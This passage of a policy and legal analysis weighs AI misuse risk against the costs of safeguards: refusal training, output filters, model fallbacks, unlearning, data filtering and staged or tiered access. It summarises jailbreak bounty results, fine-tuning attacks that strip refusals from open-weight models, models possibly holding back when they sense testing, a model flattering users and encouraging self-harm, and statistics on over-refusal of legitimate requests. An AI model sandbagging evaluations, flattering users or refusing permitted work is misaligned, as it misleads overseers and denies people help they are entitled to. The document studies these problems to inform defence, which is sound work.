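One explanation for the gap between written and physical work is that laboratory skill comes from practice, which a chatbot cannot provide. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another, which is that many participants did not use the right materials and method. They re-examined the chat records and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial for a step that required choosing the right materials. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct ones, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method.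 Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29 but only 21% of the original 56.

So part of the barrier was bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Their 41% is an upper estimate, since people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway. Better advice from newer models also doesn't establish that a trial with them would succeed. But the reanalysis is a strong reason not to treat the 2025 result as an estimate of *a* for a model released today.

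Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection even without better models. If they are right, p is higher than many people assume. A higher p makes biological attacks more worrying, but whether it makes an AI safeguard more valuable depends on a.

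Developers' own tests also suggest that a model's good answers do not always make people more capable. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had people with a little scientific training plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used only public tools, another used an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks.

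*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares developers' results, similarly finds that AI helps a great deal with information, but its effect on carrying out a whole attack looks small and uncertain and has not risen steadily from one model to the next. One possible reason is that newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may hold back, so a low score could underestimate the help a criminal would get.

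Most of these trials also studied people with little training, who may not be the most dangerous users. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found no such difference on one task, but few of their participants had much experience.

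### Which factor drives the disagreement

The hospital example shows how much the estimate depends on a. The following figures keep everything else the same, including the one-in-1,000 chance of success without the model, and exclude substitutes. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.4, as in the pooled laboratory estimate, the filter prevents $1 million in expected harm a year. If AI multiplies it by 4.16, as in the computer-based study, the filter prevents $7.9 million. At the low end of the laboratory range, the model does not help criminals, so the filter prevents no harm. A filter that costs $5 million a year would therefore be justified under the computer-based study's result but not under the pooled laboratory estimate. Neither study measured real attacks, so these figures only illustrate how much the estimate could vary.

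The size of the harm is even more uncertain in absolute terms. Righetti puts the deaths from an epidemic at 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. This range reflects uncertainty about epidemics whether or not AI is involved. The main dispute about AI is over how many more people it would make capable of deliberately causing an epidemic. Righetti's elevenfold increase accounts for most of the rise in risk, but it is based on an assumed laboratory result that nobody has yet observed in a public trial.

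The most useful new evidence for a plaintiff would therefore be a laboratory trial that tested the model without its safeguards and included participants with some training. The comparison group should have access to the internet and the best open-weight models available when the model was released. The difference between the two groups would estimate a − b directly.

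## The effects and costs of refusal training, output filters and unlearning

A plaintiff who proposes a safeguard needs evidence of s, the share of attempts in which the safeguard denies a criminal the model's help. The developer will respond with evidence of how the safeguard would have burdened everyone else. Researchers, many of them employed by developers, have measured both.

Refusal training changes how a model answers, and an output filter checks those answers from outside the model. Unlearning and data filtering are meant to leave the model without dangerous knowledge. A safeguard that works well on a hosted model may be useless once others have the weights, so evidence is needed for both settings.

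### Refusal training

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then on examples of how to respond. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more answers like the ones they preferred. If they prefer a refusal over instructions for making a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse that request and similar ones. Because this behavior is encoded in the weights, it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

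The main drawback is over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A model with strict refusal training may decline because the request contains a violent verb and the name of an animal. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests therefore tends to make it refuse more harmless ones too.

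The size of this trade-off depends heavily on the test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer set of similar prompts. They refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of the prompts in the harmful sets. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only when two other AI models both judged it to be one, so a partial answer to a harmful request did not count as a refusal.

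A plaintiff would quote the 0.4% and a developer the 45.2%. Neither figure measures over-refusal in ordinary use, because both come from sets of prompts that look dangerous, which most people rarely send. If, for example, one request in 500 resembles those in FalseReject and the model refuses 30% of them, over-refusal affects six requests in 10,000. A developer that wants to cite over-refusal as a drawback should have figures from its own traffic.

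Developers can also reduce either harmful responses or over-refusals without increasing the other. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. By contrast, in tests of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more, according to Anthropic's system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks.

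Newer models do not always make fewer false refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals when users asked models to answer as a particular kind of person, and found that the choice of model mattered more than model size. Later Llama and Qwen models refused much less often than earlier ones, but the medium-sized Gemma 2 model wrongly refused 13.18% of the time on one task, far more than the first Gemma models.

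This variation helps plaintiffs. If a comparable model already refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, the developer will struggle to argue that the trade-off was unavoidable. When a plaintiff proposes only that the model refuse more, the extra refusals of harmless requests count against that alternative.

Refusal training is much weaker against people who try to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to defeat a model's safeguards. With refusal training alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them. The researchers chose the prompts for their ability to defeat safeguards, so this result describes determined users rather than typical ones.

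Publishing the weights removes most of the remaining protection. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them small, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind of tampering removed its refusals while preserving at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Each model then scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

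In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama and Qwen models of many sizes with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous ability widened as the models got larger. A small model with no refusals has little dangerous knowledge to reveal, whereas a large one may have a great deal. Refusal training is therefore the weakest protection for the largest open-weight models, even though a court would most want it to work on those.

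### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that reads the conversation and stops the answer if it looks dangerous. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Their "constitution" is a plain-English list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. An AI model writes thousands of example conversations from the list, and engineers train the filter on them. In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the user's message and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut the answer off partway through.

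Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of a filter, which people often confuse. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most questions in a field, for a prize of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found an approach that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because Anthropic had connected the filter incorrectly, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. That mistake is relevant to negligence because a good filter can fail if it is installed carelessly.

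The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many refusals for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks instead of human testers. It blocked 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without the filter. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. A plaintiff who combined the prototype's 3,000 hours of human testing with the later version's refusal and computing figures would be describing a filter that did not exist in January 2025.

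Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, largely closed that gap. Their system uses very little compute to check the model's internal signals as it writes, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful classifier. That classifier judges the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. For a month from December 2025, the team ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on eight weapons questions without finding a universal jailbreak.

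| Version | Test of strength | Result | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | People, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | Higher than the later 2025 version |
| Later 2025 version | Automated attacks | 95% blocked, against 14% without it | 0.38 points more | 23.7% more than the model alone |
| 2026 system | People, about 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak | 0.05% | 3.5% of what an older filter used |

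The 3.5% figure is the new filter's running cost as a share of an older filter's, not the model's. If the older filter added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the new design's improvement, because when Cunningham and colleagues measured a filter of the older type themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic.

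The new filter's gain in strength is promising, but the evidence rests on a small number of findings. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older filter and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four. If attempts were independent and the new filter were no stronger, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. After paid testers had found no universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, experts outside the paid programme found some, using automated tools and much effort. Anthropic's staff ran both studies with outside testers, so a court might want an independent expert to repeat them.

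The 2026 results make a well-built filter a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative on a hosted model. But on a service that handles ten million requests a day, a rate of 0.05% means 5,000 flagged requests, some of them flagged correctly. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter caused a more noticeable rise in refusals of chemistry questions, so chemists and chemistry students have harmless requests refused more often than the average suggests.

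The filter gives no protection once the model's weights are published. It is a separate program that runs on the developer's computers, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

### From a test score to the share of attempts stopped

The test that produced the 95% figure counted messages, while s in the formula concerns people who are trying to commit a crime. The 95% is therefore not a reliable value for s, which could be higher or lower.

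A person whose request is refused can try again. If each message has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the chances are independent, someone who sends 20 messages has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one version of a request will often block the next, and a developer can suspend an account after several flags. But a criminal who keeps trying will still have a better chance of success than someone who sends a single message.

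But one answer is seldom enough. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model of a scientific process with many steps, each of which requires the attacker to get a separate answer. In a simplified version, an attacker who needs ten detailed answers and has a 60% chance of getting each, a figure taken from their most successful tester, has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. A filter that often fails could therefore still stop most attempts to build a complicated weapon, but it could stop few attempts at a crime that needs only one piece of information.

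Paid testers also differ from criminals. Testers are skilled and persistent, but they stop when they have earned their reward. Some criminals would give up at the first refusal, and others would have more time and better tools than any tester.

In the earlier hospital example, if the filter denies help to 95% of the attackers, it prevents $19 million of expected harm a year. If every attacker tries 20 times and only 36% fail, it prevents $7.2 million. A filter that costs $6 million a year is worth adding in both cases, but one that costs $10 million is worth adding only in the first. These figures are only an illustration, because the published tests concerned weapons rather than malware. An honest expert would give the jury a range for s and explain which kind of attacker each end of the range applies to.

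### Passing sensitive questions to a weaker model

A filter can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this rule covered certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes flag harmless requests but were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

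This arrangement, called a fallback, reduces both the loss to legitimate users and the harm prevented, compared with refusal. A biologist whose question goes to the weaker model still gets an answer and loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. A criminal also gets whatever help the weaker model will give. In the hospital example, suppose the weaker model adds one in 1,000 to an attacker's chance of success, compared with four in 1,000 for the strong model. A filter that catches half of the attackers then prevents $7.5 million of harm a year by rerouting them, or $10 million by refusing them. Rerouting is the better choice if legitimate users gain more than $2.5 million a year from the weaker model's answers.

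There is fairly good evidence that these safeguards work for cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the filter caught them and the fallback handled them instead. The company judged the safeguards very hard but not impossible to break. Its system card for the later Fable 5.1 reports that it found no jailbreak of critical severity for that model.

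The safeguards affect some users far more than the 5% average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside evaluations of Fable 5. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, it refused about 35%, sometimes switching to the weaker model in the middle of a task. A virologist could therefore hardly use Fable 5 for biology, while an office worker might never have noticed the safeguard.

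Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because harmful and beneficial work can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ that the vaccine protects against. Waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so the company accepted a large loss for biologists to give everyone else the model sooner.

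By 7 August, two months after launch, Anthropic had rewritten the filter's rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. The filter now let through most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but not those about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so the model was still unsuitable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic is building separate access for verified researchers, a form of staged access.

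A court would have to decide which filter to use as the comparison. In June, the realistic choices were a broad filter, a delay or a weaker safeguard, and the broad filter looks defensible against the other two. By September, a rival developer that still blocked every biology question could no longer argue that a more precise filter was infeasible. The more precise filter would also help a plaintiff injured by a model with no filter, because the safeguard that model lacked would now block fewer legitimate questions.

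According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filter also reads files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger it. For some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, which it says discourages coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Customers who build Fable 5 into their own software must set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops.

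Anthropic also tried hiding some of its safeguards but abandoned the approach within days. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, the company said that hiding them had let it target them narrowly and launch quickly with few false alarms, but called this "the wrong tradeoff" because users should know what safeguards are in place. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a further passage in which the company admits that visible safeguards are easier to work around and would, for a time, cause more false alarms. A jury that counted only blocked requests would miss the benefit to users of seeing why a model failed them.

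Like any filter, a fallback depends on the developer's computers. Someone who had the weights of the stronger model could use it directly.

### Unlearning

Refusal training and output filters leave dangerous knowledge inside the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it after training. Engineers prepare a "forget set" of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of text on everything else, then train the model to do badly on the first while maintaining its performance on the second. If this worked completely, someone who stole or downloaded the model could not recover the dangerous knowledge.

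Early results looked good until the model was retrained. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, using multiple-choice questions about biosecurity on which random guessing scores 25%. They then retrained each version in 26 ways and averaged the results.

| Version of the model | Biosecurity score | Biosecurity score after retraining | General knowledge score |
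|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Unlearning (a method called RMU) | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| Tamper-resistant training | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Unlearning reduced the model's accuracy almost to the level of guessing and lowered its general knowledge score by 1.5 points. Retraining then restored about 86% of the lost accuracy. The results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar. The quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still there, since a model that had lost it would have had to learn it again from scratch.

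Later research supports that explanation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that the most thorough outside test found unlearning not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide knowledge. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the failure to a shortcut in which the model develops parts that suppress the forbidden answers but keeps the knowledge itself, so retraining only has to switch the suppression off. The paper proposes preventing this by limiting which parts of the model can change during unlearning, and reports that its method withstands retraining much better than earlier ones.

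That may be the advance that unlearning needs, but there is reason to wait for independent tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, while independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred. A plaintiff who proposes unlearning for an open-weight model would need an expert to show that the particular method withstands attacks by independent testers on a model of that size, which would be difficult on the evidence published up to late 2026.

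Unlearning makes more sense for a hosted model, because users usually cannot retrain it. Developers of hosted models can also use filters, however, and unlearning has the disadvantage of removing knowledge that legitimate researchers use. The test questions in these studies are harmless but ask for expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so a fall from 70.5% to 31.2% also measures what a virologist or vaccine researcher would lose. The general score misses this loss because it leaves out the subjects closest to the forbidden one. A developer can switch off a filter for a verified researcher, but would have to keep a second copy of the model to restore unlearned knowledge.

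### Training a model to resist tampering

The last row of the table shows a method that Tamirisa and colleagues designed to fix the weakness. During training, engineers repeatedly simulate an attacker retraining the model and adjust the weights so that the attacker makes little progress. In the team's tests, retraining raised the biosecurity score only to 35.2%.

Across the three subjects, the model's general knowledge score fell by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss that would affect every user on every topic. A developer could fairly argue that nobody would choose a model that was so much worse when other free ones were available. If most downloaders, including criminals, chose other models, the safeguard would also prevent little harm.

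The protection has also not proved general. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five with added defences, one of which was built with this method. Each of the five lost its refusals to at least one attack. The study tested whether models still refused harmful requests, not whether they had kept dangerous knowledge, so its result does not directly contradict the earlier one. But it means that tamper-resistant training is, for now, a promising but unproven alternative.

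### Data filtering

If hidden knowledge is easy to recover, a developer might do better never to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Some were trained on a full collection of text and others on the same collection with material related to biological weapons removed.

The filtering had two stages. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, such as the names of pathogens. More than 90% of documents passed this stage and were not checked further. A small AI classifier then separated the flagged documents into ordinary and dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. The full two-stage process took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

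The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training withstood. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid some of the other safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

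These are the best published results for any safeguard on open weights, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. A criminal gang might not do that much retraining, while a government could do much more, although by then the government itself would be teaching the model biology.

The method did not stop the models from using dangerous information they were given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models found it about as well as the others. A filtered model that can search the internet could therefore fill some of the gaps in its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues observe that in such cases the model may add little, because the user could have run the same search. This argument about marginal risk is convincing for a model that only repeats what it finds, but less convincing for a much stronger model that can combine several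 papers and correct a novice's mistakes.

Another method, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics after training, did limit the use of supplied passages, and the two methods worked well together. But no combination the researchers tried withstood retraining and supplied passages at the same time.

A developer that hosts a filtered model could make use of the same weakness by connecting the model to a library of sensitive material for verified scientists only. Those scientists, but no other users, would regain much of what the filtering had removed.

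The study has several limits that matter for a legal claim. It covered only biology, and its models were far smaller and weaker than those that worry regulators. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice and similar questions and did not measure whether people could do more with their help. Filtering is also harder to apply to cyberattacks, because a model can learn to attack computers largely from ordinary programming. The hospital patient's family could propose removing malicious code from the training data, but the model may still learn to attack computers from the code that remains. A filter that removed enough ordinary code to make a difference would ruin the model for programmers. Filtering is better suited to dangers that depend on specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need.

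A developer can add an output filter in the week before launch, but it must filter training data before training begins, and fixing a mistake found later may mean retraining the model at enormous cost. A plaintiff would therefore have to show that data filtering was feasible when the developer chose its data, which could be a year or more before release. This is much easier to show for models trained since late 2025. The study was public by then, and O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had already announced some filtering, though none had explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked.

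### Comparing the safeguards

The alternative a plaintiff should name depends largely on whether the developer kept the weights. For a hosted model, an output filter has the strongest evidence, and given the 2026 figures a developer could hardly object to its cost. A fallback is a sensible variant where experts need answers. For an open-weight model, those safeguards are available only if a court accepts hosting as an alternative to releasing the weights. Otherwise the plaintiff's best candidate is data filtering, provided the danger came from specialised knowledge. Data filtering also avoids the argument over removed machine guards, because a downloader would have to add the missing knowledge rather than remove a safeguard.

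| Safeguard | Harm stopped in tests | Main costs | Durability once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 59.7% to 98.4% of harmful prompts (2026), but 14% of jailbreaks (2025) | Refuses 0.4% to 45.2% of harmless look-alikes, depending on the test | Poor: all 21 models tested lost their refusals |
| Output filter | 95% of automated attacks (2025); no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours (2026) | 0.05% of traffic flagged (2026); probably under 1% more computing | None: it is not part of the weights |
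| Fallback to a weaker model | Cuts help to about the weaker model's level | Under 5% of sessions at launch, but nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions | None: it runs on the developer's computers |
| Unlearning | Biosecurity score cut from 70.5% to 31.2% (2024) | 1.5 points of general knowledge, plus nearby expertise | Poor: retraining restored most of the score |
| Tamper-resistant training | Biosecurity score cut to 28.1% (2024) | 10.6 points of general knowledge on average | Mixed: good in its inventors' tests, but refusals failed in later ones |
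| Data filtering | Removes most of the targeted knowledge, unless someone supplies it | Under 1% of training computing; nearby expertise; must precede training | Best so far: withstood 10,000 steps of retraining |

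## Staged release and withholding weights

Filters and training methods change how a model answers. A developer can also leave the model as it is and limit who gets it, or when. In a staged release, the developer gives access to one group at a time and checks for problems before adding the next. Under tiered access, verified users get abilities that the general public does not.

OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February the company announced a version with 1.5 billion weights but published only one with 124 million, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. The pauses gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility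 of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 and the August version's 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI also said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was less effective than it might have been because two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own reconstruction of the full model in August.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a far more dangerous model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the company had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation,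 and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use so that these organisations could repair their software before criminals had a comparable model.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

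A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that pass sensitive requests to a weaker model. Glasswing members could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. The defenders had had exclusive access to this class of model for nine weeks before the public release.

In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

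Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 (62%) as serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The number of patches is low partly because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. A joint report by three security organisations, quoted by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

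In the formula for harm avoided, limiting access reduces N, the number of people who attempt a crime with the model's help. Repairs made during the head start lower an attacker's chance of success with or without the model and, unlike limited access, continue to help after the public release. Anthropic's figures are counts of flaws rather than attacks, so an expert would have to estimate how many of those flaws criminals would otherwise have found and used.

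Anthropic's decision to end the restricted period is open to question. In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards a general release would need. On 9 June it judged its safeguards robust enough. Its evidence included more than 1,000 hours of outside testing that produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. A plaintiff's lawyer would contrast the two statements. Anthropic could answer that it had deliberately set the filters to block too much. Staged release leaves a dated record of what the developer knew each time it widened access, which can help either party.

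### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began by verifying people rather than selecting institutions. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February alongside the company's GPT-5.3-Codex model, explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it. OpenAI cannot tell which from the request alone, so it asks for evidence about the person. OpenAI planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

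Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and the kind of identity check banks run on customers. Since September they have also had to sign in with a physical security key, so a thief can't sign in with a stolen password alone.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the ordinary model refused and the version for verified users wrote it. When the user then asked to try the attack on a live website, the version for verified users also refused, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI limited to a small group of specialists, complied. OpenAI had trained that model mainly to refuse less, and it was no more capable than the ordinary one.

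In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists. It tested its models on advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack, and reported the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests for the public and 2.0% under Blue, while the specialist model completed 95.0% under Red. Blue removes the external filters, but the model's own refusal training still applies, so verification at that level hardly helps with the most advanced work. It may help much more with everyday defence, which this test did not cover. Estimates of the benefits of tiered access should therefore measure each tier separately.

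About 2,000 organisations have approval, OpenAI reports, and the company offered the programme to states and utilities after attacks on American water systems.

The head start can also be very short. OpenAI delayed its GPT-6 Astra model after it reached "critical" hacking abilities in tests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI released the model on 3 September to Daybreak organisations first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A lead of a few days may be useful for spotting problems with the model, but it gives defenders little time to repair anything, since Anthropic had found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average.

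By October Anthropic had also moved to tiers open to application, and Glasswing's members were to join the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
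| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Applicants for the Red Team tier must vouch that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, and must show evidence of their work, such as professional certificates. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government. It also generally stores members' data so that it can look for misuse. These extra measures are necessary because an identity check doesn't show how someone will behave, so a dishonest employee of an approved firm would pass it.

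Since both companies now run such programmes, a competitor with a similar hosted model would struggle to argue that tiered access is infeasible.

### Why publishing weights is a different kind of decision

All of these programmes depend on the developer's control of the model. If Anthropic finds that a member is misusing Mythos, it can withdraw that member's access, which it could not do if it had published the weights.

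*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working even if OpenAI had removed the model from every website.

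The developer also cannot restore safeguards that downloaders remove, send a repair to every copy, or see who is using the model. This makes it harder to learn from experience, because nobody has a full record of the harms or the benefits.

In June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all access to them from 12 June until 1 July. Nobody could have carried out the order if the models' weights had been published.

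### What waiting is worth

When a decision is irreversible, a developer that may soon learn more has a reason to wait, even if publishing today looks worthwhile on average.

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now, or host the model for six months and then decide. Open weights would bring users $10 million more benefit than hosting in the first six months and $40 million more after that. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, criminals with the weights would do an extra $60 million of harm in the first six months and an extra $340 million after that.

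Publishing now brings $50 million of benefit and an expected loss of $40 million (10% of $400 million), so it is worth $10 million more than never publishing. But suppose six months of hosting and testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then publish the model only if it is safe, which has an expected value of $36 million (90% of $40 million).

| Decision | Average value compared with never publishing |
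|---|---|
| Publish now | $10 million |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, publish | $6 million |
| Wait, with tests that catch half of dangerous models | $21 million |
| Wait, with tests that catch every dangerous model | $36 million |

Delay has no value in itself. In this example, a developer that waits and learns nothing loses $10 million of benefits to avoid $6 million of expected harm. Waiting is the better choice if the tests would catch a dangerous model more than about 13% of the time, assuming they never raise a false alarm.

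If the developer could recall the weights, its best choice would be to publish immediately and recall them if they proved dangerous, which would be worth $40 million. Without recall, its best choice is to wait for tests that catch every dangerous model, which is worth $36 million. Being unable to recall the weights therefore costs the developer $4 million in this example.

The answer would change if another company published an equally useful and equally dangerous model after six months, because this developer's choice would make no difference from then on. Publishing now would be worth $4 million, and waiting would be worth nothing. A court that counts only models that already exist would not let the developer rely on a prediction that this will happen.

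### The case for open weights

Withholding weights gives up substantial benefits, some of them for safety. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier. The researchers who showed how easily retraining defeats unlearning needed weights that companies had published. A developer that hosts its model can choose who examines it and may change it during a study.

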